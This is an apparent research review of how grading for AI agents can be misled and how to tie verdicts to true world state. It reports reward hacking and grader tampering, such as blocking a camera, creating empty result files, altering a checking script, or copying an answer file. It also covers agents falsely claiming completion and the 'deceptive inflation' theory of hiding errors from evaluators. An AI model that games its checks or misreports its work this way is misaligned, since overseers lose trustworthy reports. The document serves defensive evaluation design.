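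A script's reliability also depends on how it gets its evidence. If the host copies a file, it gets whatever the file contains at that moment. If it instead queries a program on the virtual machine, the check also depends on that program reporting correctly, and the agent may have reconfigured it.

WebArena gives its agents less control because the sites run on a separate server, and an agent limited to a browser can change their records only in ways the sites allow. It can still make the wrong change, but it can't make the database show a forum post that doesn't exist. For question-answering tasks, the designers also have to keep the reference answers out of the agent's reach.

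Coding benchmarks can have less separation between agent and grader than WebArena or OSWorld. In SWE-bench, an agent gets a description of a real software bug and submits a change to the code. The evaluator applies the change inside a container, an isolated environment for running software, then runs tests there and reads the output. That output is only an observation of how the program behaves, although running the program makes the evaluation look like a check of the world state. The output also comes from an environment that the agent's submission can alter. An interactive grader that runs commands on the agent's machine has a similar weakness.

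In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten popular agent benchmarks with an automated tool from UC Berkeley and found 219 flaws. These flaws allowed an agent to get near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task.

Cui and colleagues found that OSWorld's scripts rejected some successful runs but accepted no failed ones. This is consistent with the result above because their runs came from an agent that was trying to do the tasks. A script can accept almost no failed runs from such an agent and still accept nearly every run from one that exploits the script's flaws.

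### What patching fixed

Wang and colleagues also used their tool to repair the benchmarks. A coding agent patched each benchmark to fix the known flaws, and the tool then audited the new version from scratch.

After one round, almost none of the original exploits worked. But when the tool looked for new ones, the share of tasks it could pass without doing them had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were among those that remained highly exploitable. Retesting only the original exploits would have made nearly every benchmark look fixed.

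They repeated the process on the four benchmarks that had improved most: WebArena, OSWorld, AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro. Within three rounds, WebArena and OSWorld had no vulnerable tasks left, and fewer than 10% of the tasks on each of the other two were still vulnerable.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the benchmarks' original designs. Those that stayed secure separated the agent well from the evaluator and used deterministic scoring. In some of the others, the agent and the evaluator run in the same process, so the agent can get around a patch to the evaluator's code. Fixing these benchmarks would require moving the evaluator out of the agent's reach.

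The zeros are encouraging, but they mean only that this tool, running on Claude Code, found no further exploits, and a stronger model might find some. The original checks on both benchmarks already rejected some correct work, and the zeros don't show whether the patched checks reject more. Developers could test this by running the patched checks on attempts that people have confirmed as successful.

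## When an agent can alter what the grader reads

The benchmark audit used a tool built to look for exploits. Most agents in the earlier cases weren't built for that, yet some of them still got high scores for work they hadn't done. The table compares what each grader read and what the agent could do to it.

| Case | What the grader reads | Who writes it | What the agent can do to it | Trained against it? | What researchers observed |
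|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid | The agent's view of the plants | The simulator | Stand on a cell that makes every plant look watered | Yes | High visible reward, poor hidden score |
| Fake diamonds | The agent's view of the goal area | The simulator | Cover the view with pictures of diamonds | No | Nothing, since this is a theoretical example |
| MiniHack's eat event | The game's message line | The game | Eat something else that prints an accepted phrase | Built for training | A gap in the code, but no reported exploit |
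| NetHack's Oracle task | Symbols on the map | The game | Hallucinate until a monster looks like the Oracle | Yes | About 30% success, though the agent almost never left the first level |
| Grasping robot (2017) | Video clips | A simulated camera | Put its hand between the camera and the item | Yes | The robot only appeared to grasp |
| Mug, cloth and book | Camera images | A real camera | Produce images unlike the classifier's training data | Yes | No successes in 10 trials of each task |
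| Middle drawer | Eight video frames | A simulated camera | Open the upper drawer instead | Yes, with a control | Wrong-drawer failures rose 10.9 points, against 1.6 in the control |
| Screenshot judges (OSReward) | Screenshots, thoughts and actions | The computer and the agent | Claim success, or choose the final screen | No | Three false acceptances for every false rejection |
| Interactive grader | Screenshots, files, settings and the interface | The computer and the agent | Edit files and settings | Yes, in one experiment | 34.0% success on OSWorld, against 34.9% with scripts as the reward |
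| WebArena's checks | The answer, the page address and the site's content | The agent, the browser and the site | Write any answer, but change the site only through its pages | No | The checks missed 16–25% of successes |
| OSWorld's scripts | Files and settings | The agent and its programs | Write the file or line that a script looks for | Yes, but not in the audit | The audit tool could pass tasks without doing them |

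The agent could affect some of the evidence in every row, even where the grader reads files or records. Write access alone therefore doesn't predict which agents will mislead a grader. The clearest exploits all come from agents trained on the grader's verdicts.

### How the evidence and the state come apart

An agent can separate the evidence from the state in five ways:

- It writes the evidence itself. Several judges in Sun and colleagues' OSReward benchmark accepted an agent's account of running "git status", although the command never appeared on the screen.
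- It chooses what is in view. OpenAI's robot blocked the camera with its hand, and a desktop agent decides which window to leave open at the end.
- It changes the display but not the record. The hallucinating NetHack agent saw the Oracle's symbol while the game engine still had a different monster in that cell.
- It changes the record itself. An agent with a command line can create an empty res.png, and a script that looks for the file name will find it.
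- It reaches a different outcome that looks the same to the grader, as when the drawer policy opened the upper drawer.

One attempt can combine several of these. For example, an agent could leave an unsaved edit on the screen and then report that it saved the file.

Everitt and colleagues use "gaming" to mean getting reward without doing the intended task, and they treat input tampering as one kind of gaming. An agent that blocks the camera is tampering with its input. Opening the wrong drawer is also gaming, but it isn't tampering because the camera still shows the drawers accurately.

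Some grading errors aren't caused by anything the agent did. Rerunning a judge on the same record can change its verdict, and a website's redesign can break a script. In MiniHack, a goblin that walks over the sink can trigger the penalty meant for the agent.

The stale spreadsheet is less clear-cut. The agent in Shi and colleagues' example gained nothing when the window failed to refresh, but it could have avoided the error by working in the window. The same delay could also help a bad attempt. If an agent entered and saved the right numbers in the window, then overwrote the file with wrong ones from the command line, the screen might still show the right numbers. Training can teach an agent to exploit an error that began as an accident if the agent's choices affect how often it happens.

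### Why intent isn't needed

An agent can learn to mislead a grader without intending to, or even representing that a grader exists. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whatever the reason for the high score. The drawer policy sometimes opened the wrong drawer before fine-tuning, and training made this more frequent. Luo and colleagues found that optimizing more gently only slowed this down, since wrong-drawer failures increased as the policy moved further from its starting point.

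Singh and colleagues point out that selection also exploits a classifier's false acceptances, but not its false rejections, because the policy is trained to get high scores.

Intent could still affect which exploits an agent finds. Without it, training can only reinforce behaviour that the agent happens to produce. An agent that understood its grader could work out an exploit in advance, as the audit tool did. But selection alone can produce elaborate exploits, as the NetHack agent shows.

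### What each case is evidence for

The tomato grid, the Oracle task, the grasping robot, the image classifiers and the drawer all show selection by training, but the drawer experiment is the strongest evidence, because Luo and colleagues trained a control on the true state and measured both policies in the same way. OpenAI's account of the grasping robot gives no rate, so it shows only that the trick can happen. In the mug, cloth and book tasks, the failures alone don't prove that the policies fooled the classifier. The main evidence that they did is that the policies succeeded once the classifier also learned from the policies' own states and from a user's answers.

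Screenshot judges and WebArena's checks both made mistakes when grading finished runs. These results show where a grader is weak, but not whether an agent would learn to exploit the weakness. Some of the mistakes, such as rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected format, would give an agent nothing to exploit.

The fake diamonds and the delusion box come from theory, and the gaps in MiniHack's events come from reading its code, so these examples show only what an agent could do. The benchmark audit is stronger evidence because its exploits worked, but it used a tool that searched for them.

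### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A human grader can also have a partial view. For example, someone who rates a chatbot's answer may not see the web pages the chatbot used. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when developers train on such ratings. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train the 2017 robot, in which people compare pairs of attempts.

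Their main result relies on four assumptions:

- The agent sees the whole state, while the person sees only observations. The same state always produces the same observation.
- The person forms a belief about what probably happened and values each attempt at its average return under that belief. The return is the total reward.
- The person chooses between two attempts with values V and V′ at random, picking the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(V − V′))). A larger β makes the choices follow the values more closely.
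- The algorithm has unlimited comparisons and treats them as if the person had seen everything.

The choice probabilities then reveal how much better one attempt looks than another. The algorithm learns this *apparent return*, G_obs, instead of the true return, G. For each attempt, Lang and colleagues define two errors:

overestimation: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
underestimation: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs).

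The paper compares the policy that looks best with the policy that is best. The first shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher average apparent return than the second. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower average true return, meaning that it does worse work in order to give the person a fairer impression of that work. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

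They prove that if neither policy is optimal by the other's standard, the one that looks best must show at least one of these problems. The reasoning is short. Averaged over a policy's attempts,

apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation.

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return than the truly best policy, but a lower true return. Its overestimation minus its underestimation must therefore be larger than the best policy's, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

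In their example, an agent has installed graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The person sees only a log. The agent can add code to its command that discards error messages, but the log records a successful installation either way. Suppose that hiding a failure subtracts another point.

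If the log ends after the drivers, the agent may have stopped, for a return of 1, or hidden a failure, for a return of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. A person who considers these equally likely estimates the return at −2. A visible failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4, so hiding it raises the person's estimate by 2 points. The table gives average returns for this case and for one where success is unlikely and the person is more suspicious.

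| After installing the drivers | True, 50% chance of success | Apparent, 50% suspicion | True, 10% chance of success | Apparent, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, hiding errors looks best to the grader, although logging them is actually best. Hiding them raises the average overestimation from 0 to 1.5, which makes it deceptive inflation. The true loss is only half a point, because hiding an error doesn't make the installation more likely to fail.

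Suspicion helps only if it is strong enough. Let h be the probability the person gives to a hidden failure and r the penalty for hiding one. A log that ends after the drivers then looks worth 1 − h(5 + r). This is better than the −4 for a logged failure whenever

h < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, the threshold is about 83%, so a person who is 80% sure that such a log conceals a failure would still train the agent to hide its errors. That belief might also have been reasonable at the start and become wrong during training, because once the agent always tries CUDA and hides its errors, every log that ends after the drivers conceals a failure. If the person knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly about it, the average apparent return would equal the average true return.

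In the second case, the agent should stop, but a suspicious person would take the short log as a sign of a hidden failure. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail and records the result. This behavior is overjustification because it reduces the average underestimation from 5.4 to 0 but also reduces the true return from 1 to −2.5.

Lang and colleagues also ran the example on a computer, and the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them at the predicted threshold. The experiment used a simulated person who made choices by the assumed formula, so the result confirms the mathematics but not the model of human judgment. Real people don't calculate expected returns over every possible history. The model also excludes an agent that directly tells the person how its work went, unless the message counts as part of the state.

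The same arithmetic applies to any grader whose score is on the same scale as the truth. On the drawer task, training with the reward model raised the average score from that model by 0.137, compared with 0.062 for the control, but success rose no more than in the control, as one would expect from deceptive inflation.

None of the cases clearly shows overjustification. But a judge that rejects runs without visible proof gives an agent a reason to take extra steps to display its work. That would be overjustification only if the extra steps made the result worse for the user. Reopening a file does little harm, but restarting a program just to display a setting could lose someone's unsaved work.

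### Do real agents exploit these channels?

One objection is that these exploits are rare outside toy problems. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that reinforcement-learning agents were mostly not capable of serious tampering. As a possible real-world example, they offered only the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes.

Some later results also support the objection. Johannsmeier and Narang's assembly robots trained on image classifiers' verdicts and still nearly always succeeded, and Cui and colleagues found no failed runs among those OSWorld's scripts had accepted. An agent trained on the interactive grader's verdicts did about as well as one trained on scripts. It presumably would have done worse if it had mainly learned to fool the grader.

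However, these results don't show that exploits are rare when a grader has a weakness and an agent trains on its verdicts. A human supervised the assembly robots, and the agents in Cui and colleagues' comparison weren't training on the scripts' verdicts. The audit tool's findings also make lack of capability a weaker explanation.

In Luo and colleagues' smaller experiments, with the fixed noise sequences, wrong-object failures became more common in 11 of 20 training runs, across both tasks, two reward models and two training algorithms. The researchers chose tasks with a tempting wrong object, so this isn't an estimate of how often training leads to exploitation in robots generally, but it suggests that exploitation is neither rare nor inevitable under those conditions.

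Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of language models, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, as detailed evidence that deceptive behaviour can emerge when evaluators have partial information or limited time. They consider this behaviour consistent with deceptive inflation.

A judge can often accept an agent's failed runs even if the agent wasn't trained against it. On WebVoyager's tasks, the benchmark's own judge accepted 74.6% of Fara-7B's runs, while Rosset and colleagues' stricter judge accepted 37.9%. The true success rate is probably somewhere in between, but training on the benchmark judge's verdicts would probably still reward many failed runs from the start.

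Exploits that work are also hard to count, because they look like real successes. Rosset and colleagues examined 30 web-agent runs that another benchmark's expert annotators had labelled successful, and judged eight of them failures. Some of this disagreement may come from different standards, but it means human labels can't be relied on to reveal every exploit.

The most useful missing evidence would come from a version of the drawer experiment for computer use. Sumyk and Kosovan's agent improved on OSWorld after training on a weak screenshot judge, but as in the drawer experiment, a rising success rate could hide a growing number of failures that the judge accepts. A better test would run the judge and a check of the machine's state on the same attempts throughout training, and report how many failures the judge accepts at each stage. Comparing these results with those of a second agent,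 trained on the machine check, would show how much of any increase in accepted failures came from training on the judge.

Evidence from deployed agents would be harder to collect, because a user who sees the same final screen as the judge has no reason to complain until they open the file. Researchers could instead inspect the files and settings after a random sample of real tasks, with the users' permission, and compare them with what the agents reported.

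## Design choices that tie the verdict to world state

Inspecting users' files would show how often a grader was wrong. A developer can also prevent some of these errors by choosing what the grader reads, where it runs and when it checks.

### Reading the record instead of the display

An application usually keeps a record, such as a file or a database, and uses it to draw the display. *OpenComputer*, from May 2026, grades 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications by reading these records. A coding agent wrote a checking program for each application that supports about 18 kinds of query about the application's state. Depending on the application, the program reads from a debugging port, opens a database or parses a saved file. Each task combines about seven checks, and the reward is the share that pass.

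The developers had people judge 120 finished runs. The checks matched the human verdict on 113 of them, while a model that judged from screenshots and the agent's trace matched it on 95. In one example, the agent was supposed to type "alpha" and "beta" into neighbouring spreadsheet cells but typed both into one cell. The two results look almost the same on screen, but the workbook shows what each cell contains.

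Much of this lead came from debugging. The developers ran the checks on 450 easy tasks and compared the results with a model's verdicts, which differed on 159 tasks. The checks were at fault in 76 of these, and an automatic repair process fixed 68. Before the repairs, the checks had agreed with people on about 85% of the 120 runs, compared with 79% for the judge.

One faulty check was for darktable, a photo editor. The agent had tagged three photos correctly, but the check queried a database file where darktable no longer stores tags. The query failed, and the check reported that the tags didn't exist. A check that returned "no verdict" after a failed query would at least not have marked the agent's work as a failure.

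*AndroidWorld* (2024) does something similar for phones. It uses the Android Debug Bridge, a tool that lets a computer control a phone, to read files, settings and app databases. If the task is to delete an entry, it checks that the row is gone from the database. When reading the state is impractical, it checks the elements on the screen instead.

This doesn't work for most commercial apps, because much of their data is on the company's servers. In *MobileGym*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore built browser-based imitations of 12 everyday apps, including WeChat and Spotify, and 16 system apps. The agent sees only screenshots, while the grader reads the complete state as structured data.

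An everyday app took three to four days of one person's work, and all 28 apps took about 60 days. Adding tasks is now much faster, since one developer working with coding agents recently added 30 in about eight hours. The imitation apps leave out less common features and anything that happens only on a company's servers, such as fraud checks.

### Keeping the evidence out of the agent's reach

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can read or change the database only through a fixed set of tools, such as one for returning delivered items. At the end, a program compares the whole database with the one the correct changes would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for any information the customer needed.

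| System | What the check reads | Where the check runs | What the agent can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenComputer | Application state and files | Inside the agent's desktop | Mouse and keyboard, plus a command line in one experiment |
| AndroidWorld | The phone's files, databases and settings | Outside the phone | The phone's interface |
| MobileGym | The simulated phone's complete state | In the benchmark's own code | Taps, swipes, typing and similar actions |
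| τ-bench | The database and the agent's messages | In the benchmark's own code | Database tools and messages |

Of the four, only OpenComputer runs its checks inside the agent's sandbox. It uploads the checking programs before the agent starts and runs them afterwards. An agent that only clicks around a drawing program will probably never find them, but one with a command line could in principle read or edit them. *OpenComputer* reports no case of this.

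AndroidWorld is in between, as OSWorld is. Its checks run elsewhere, but the data come from the device that the agent has been using.

The separation is strongest in τ-bench. Only seven tools can change the shop's database and only six can change the airline's, so a developer can read the code for those tools and know everything an agent could do to either database. The agent can still make wrong changes, such as using the booking tool to charge for the wrong number of bags, but the final comparison would catch this. The drawback is that few real jobs restrict an agent this much.

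Developers can't easily add this separation later. In the earlier audit, repairs to benchmarks often failed when the agent could alter the environment where the checks ran.

### Looking again after the agent stops

A grader that can't read the record can still make a fresh observation. It can log in to a shop from another computer and open the order page, reopen a file, or use a second camera, so the agent no longer chooses what is in view. For example, a camera at another angle would probably have shown the gap between the 2017 robot's hand and the item. But the agent must not be able to interfere with the second camera.

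The interactive graders in the earlier tests made this kind of observation, using several times as many tokens as a screenshot verdict. The information given to such a grader can also affect its report. Suh and colleagues give the task to the judge that inspects the machine, but withhold the agent's account of its work. Other models describe what changed at each step without being told the task or the purpose of the step. Suh and colleagues reason that a model told that the agent meant to save a file can't reliably determine whether the file was saved.

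An annotator reviewed 19 runs that the inspecting judge had rejected and agreed with 16 of the rejections. In two of the three mistakes, the judge had read outdated values from saved files, so these files aren't always more current than the screen. But the screen left out more, since six of the 16 real failures happened inside a script and never appeared on it. A second judge, which worked from descriptions of the screen, couldn't locate any of these six, though it came close to the right step in nine of the other ten.

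Fresh observations can also show whether a change lasts. Suh and colleagues give as examples a spreadsheet that the agent closes before saving, an edited picture that it never exports, and a bookmark that doesn't persist. All three look right in every screenshot. A grader can catch these failures by reading only what is on the disk, or by restarting the application before checking.

OpenComputer tries to save the agent's work before running its checks, at least in applications where this matters, much as one of OSWorld's checks does. But one of OpenComputer's sample tasks tells the agent to save a sales workbook, then checks that it was saved. If this save runs before that check, an agent that forgot to save could pass. Skipping it would be safer whenever saving is part of the task.

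### Checking for unwanted changes

An agent can do what the user asked and also send a message nobody wanted. To catch this, Wu and colleagues compare the simulated phone's entire state before and after each run and report any change the task doesn't allow. They tested nine models on 256 tasks. The table shows five of the models, and its last column is calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Success | Runs with unwanted changes | Runs with a false claim of completion | Failures with a false claim |
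|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 83% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.0% | 4.7% | 33.6% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 45.7% | 14.5% | 34.0% | 63% |
| AutoGLM-Phone-9B | 20.0% | 12.6% | 39.6% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 9.4% | 10.0% | 15.9% | 18% |

Models that complete more tasks don't always cause fewer unwanted changes. Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest rate of unwanted changes among the nine models, although only two completed more tasks. Success rate alone therefore doesn't show how often an agent causes unwanted changes.

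τ-bench's ordinary check already catches unwanted changes, because any extra change makes the database differ from the correct one. But the check requires every task to have exactly one correct final database. To find ambiguous instructions, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and examined the tasks with low success rates.

When several outcomes are acceptable, the task's author has to specify which changes are allowed. This would be harder on an ordinary desktop, where programs constantly write logs and temporary files. A grader can compare only the data that matter to the user. *OpenMobile-2* (2026) does this in a phone benchmark of 215 tasks by checking how the apps' business data changed.

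Comparing the start and end states also misses harm that leaves no trace in the end state, such as a message that the agent sends and then deletes. A log of events could catch this. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), the ToolSandbox benchmark checks for forbidden events as well as milestones during and at the end of a run.

Developers also have to decide how heavily to penalize unwanted changes. When Wu and colleagues trained an agent, a run that reached its goal but caused unwanted changes kept 80% of its reward. Ignoring partial credit, a careless method would still earn more reward on average than a careful one if it succeeded more than 1.25 times as often.

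### Treating the agent's report as a claim

The last two columns of the table show why a grader shouldn't rely on an agent's claim that it completed the task. A grader that did would accept 83% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failed runs. It would accept a much smaller share of Qwen3-VL-4B's, but only because that model rarely declares a failed task complete.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) apply this principle in *Veritas* to graders written by a coding agent. Their instructions require graders to base the verdict on the database when both the conversation and the database bear on a requirement. They added this rule after seeing generated graders accept runs in which the two conflicted.

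In one customer-service task, an ordinary coding agent wrote a grader that accepted a run because the conversation included a date of birth, even though the database recorded no identity check. The grader written under the new rule rejected the run. Removing all the instructions about evidence lowered agreement with the benchmark's verdicts from 0.79 to 0.73, measured by a version of Cohen's κ that counts missing verdicts as errors. This is only weak support for the rule itself, because the instructions also contain other advice and the researchers ran each version only once.

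When the user asks a question, the agent's answer is also the result, so the grader has to read it. MobileGym makes the agent fill in a form with separate fields for numbers, dates and choices, whereas some of WebArena's checks search the answer for the right text. A number field holds only one value, and the check can allow a small tolerance. The agent gets 15 extra steps to complete the form, but it fails if it types "34°C" in a number field, so the score partly measures how well it follows the format.

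A well-designed form doesn't help if the agent can look up the expected answers. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the data company Scale AI that was supposed to write two financial risk reports. It skipped the analysis, opened the file of expected answers and copied the text word for word. The copied text passed. Keeping that file on another machine would have prevented this, but a better method of comparing the agent's work with it wouldn't have.

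### Testing a grader before trusting it

A developer can test a grader by giving it work that is known to be wrong. Scale AI used coding models to write 603 checking programs, all of which gave full marks to the reference answers. Its researchers then took the deliverables for 38 tasks and changed the most important number in each. None of the 38 programs failed the corrupted version. Twenty-five gave it full marks, and the other 13 lowered the score by at most 10.7%.

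The small penalties came from averaging. If a task has seven equally weighted checks, a fatal error that fails only one of them still leaves a score of 86%. Shi and colleagues at Scale AI recommend adding a "hard gate", a condition that fails the whole task if it isn't met. OpenComputer's success rate treats every check this way. GPT-5.4 had an average reward of 88.4% on OpenComputer but fully completed only 68.3% of the tasks, so a developer who trained on the average would reward many incomplete runs.

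An even simpler way to test a grader is to run an agent that does nothing. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that stops immediately scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, while GPT-4o scored about 35% in the original tests. In some of these tasks, the customer asks for a refund that the rules forbid, so the agent should check the ticket and refuse. The database looks the same whether the agent refuses or does nothing.

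*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that adds telephone support. The program that generates these new tasks checks that each problem stays unsolved until every step of the solution is complete. This rules out tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing or skipping a step.

Zhang and colleagues tested 146 of τ²-bench's airline and banking tasks more thoroughly. For each task, they started from the reference solution and made several variants:

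- a run that does nothing, which should fail;
- near misses, which leave out one step or slightly change one value, and should also fail;
- equivalent runs, which add something harmless and should pass.

The checks gave the right verdict on every variant for only 89 tasks. On another 33, they rejected doing nothing but accepted at least one near miss, catching only 53% of near misses on average. On the remaining 24, doing nothing passed the database comparison, and 23 of these had no other check. The checks never rejected an equivalent run. They read the true record from outside the agent's reach, so most of these errors come from what they test rather than where they get their data.

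The equivalent runs matter because a grader that is too strict can pass every test that uses faulty work and still reject correct work. On a set of command-line tasks, the graders generated by Zhang and colleagues' own system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

Testing on work of known quality is useful for model judges too. Scale AI's judge gave a perfect financial memo a score of 0.5 because the software that prepared the judge's input had left out the charts. Adding a vision model raised the score to 0.98. The judge also gave three identical copies of another piece of work scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175, which a developer would want to know before using its scores as a reward.

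*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a different test, which replays a successful run without looking at the screen. On OSWorld, a small program that did this scored 71.1%, slightly more than the model whose recorded actions it replayed. The program had mostly done the tasks it was given credit for, but the score is little evidence of whether it could do them from a different starting point. On a benchmark that varies the data, the appearance and the starting screen, the same method scored only 6.9%.

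Constructed errors may be easier to judge than those of real agents, so a developer should also compare the grader's verdicts on real runs with human labels. The sample should include plenty of difficult cases, since even the best judge in Sun and colleagues' OSReward benchmark did much worse on those. When possible, the labellers should inspect the machine.

Neither test shows what happens once an agent trains on the grader's verdicts. To find out, a developer needs to compare that agent with a control trained on the true state, as in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment. MobileGym would be convenient for running the same comparison on phone agents, since one server can run hundreds of copies and the true state is always available. Wu and colleagues have already trained an agent there on state-based rewards, raising its success rate from 9.4% to 22.2%. That agent could serve as the control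 for one trained on a screenshot judge's verdicts.

### The slide export under five graders

The earlier slide-export task, in which the agent has to save a slide as res.png on the Desktop, shows how these choices work together. Five graders could check the result:

1. **Final screenshot.** A judge sees the last screen, which shows the slide editor.
2. **Full record.** A judge sees every screenshot and every command the agent ran.
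3. **File name.** A script on the agent's machine looks for res.png on the Desktop.
4. **Picture.** A script on the same machine opens res.png and compares it with a reference picture.
5. **Outside check.** Another computer reads the machine's disk with its own software, compares res.png with a reference the agent never had access to, and compares the user's other files with a copy from before the run.

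The table assumes that the judges accept a run unless they see a problem, and that every grader makes good use of its evidence.

| What happened | Final screenshot | Full record | File name | Picture | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cancelled the export | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| It saved the picture in Documents | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
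| The save failed without a warning | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| It exported the wrong slide | May reject | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| It created an empty res.png | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| It exported nothing but altered the script to report success | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| It exported the right slide but deleted another file | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
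| It exported the right slide at an unusual size | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | May reject | May reject |

Grading from the full record works surprisingly well here. It gets only the silent failure wrong, and it catches several problems that the scripts on the machine miss, because the record includes the agent's commands. In practice, though, a judge has to notice the one important command in a long run, and the earlier results suggest that judges often don't.

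The outside check catches every failure in the table, but it takes the most work to build. It also has to wait until the machine finishes writing to disk, or it could miss a file that the agent saved correctly. And it might reject the picture for its unusual size, even though the user never specified a size, because the disk's contents don't show which differences matter.

All three file-based graders also depend on the starting state. If a correct res.png is already on the Desktop, an agent that does nothing will pass. D'Oro and colleagues recommend checking automatically that a task is possible and not already complete at the start. Of the ten existing benchmarks they reviewed, seven fully met their standard for reading internal state, but none fully met the standard for checking the starting state.

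### When observations are the better choice

On a live website or in a commercial app, a grader often has only observations, but developers can still train agents on imitations where the state is readable. When Wu and colleagues tried their trained agent on a real phone, its success rate on 59 tasks rose from 32.2% to 72.9%. This shows that skills learned from state-based rewards can carry over to real apps. The figures don't measure how the agent would do in general, because the tasks were chosen partly for its success on them in simulation.

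The researchers still had to check all the runs on the real phone by hand, because two model judges each made 12 errors on 118 runs, partly on different ones.

Sometimes the user cares about appearance. In the diagram editor Draw.io, a script can confirm that an arrow exists, but it may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the right two boxes. OpenComputer excluded 17 tasks with requirements of this kind from its benchmark, which keeps the scores reproducible but leaves those skills untested. Once Scale AI's judge could see charts, it caught a bar that showed a loss as a gain.

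Other requirements concern how the agent behaved. A τ-bench agent can return the right item without getting the customer's confirmation, which breaks the shop's rules but leaves the database correct. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that passing their check may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for success. A grader has to read the conversation to tell whether the customer confirmed.

Scripts can also reject valid work because their authors had a particular route in mind. According to Scale AI, one OSWorld 2.0 task asks the agent to schedule a meeting, and a small difference in formatting or timing gets a zero, the same score as not trying. A model judge may handle such differences more sensibly, but a better script can also help. τ²-bench's telephone-support tasks check only conditions such as whether the customer's phone has service, so any repair that restores service will pass.

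For open-ended work, Scale AI combines the two kinds of grader. Professionals first write down what good work requires. Scripts then check whatever they can check exactly, such as totals and counts, and a model judges the rest. The developer still has to decide which grader checks each requirement, and to test both graders with faulty work.
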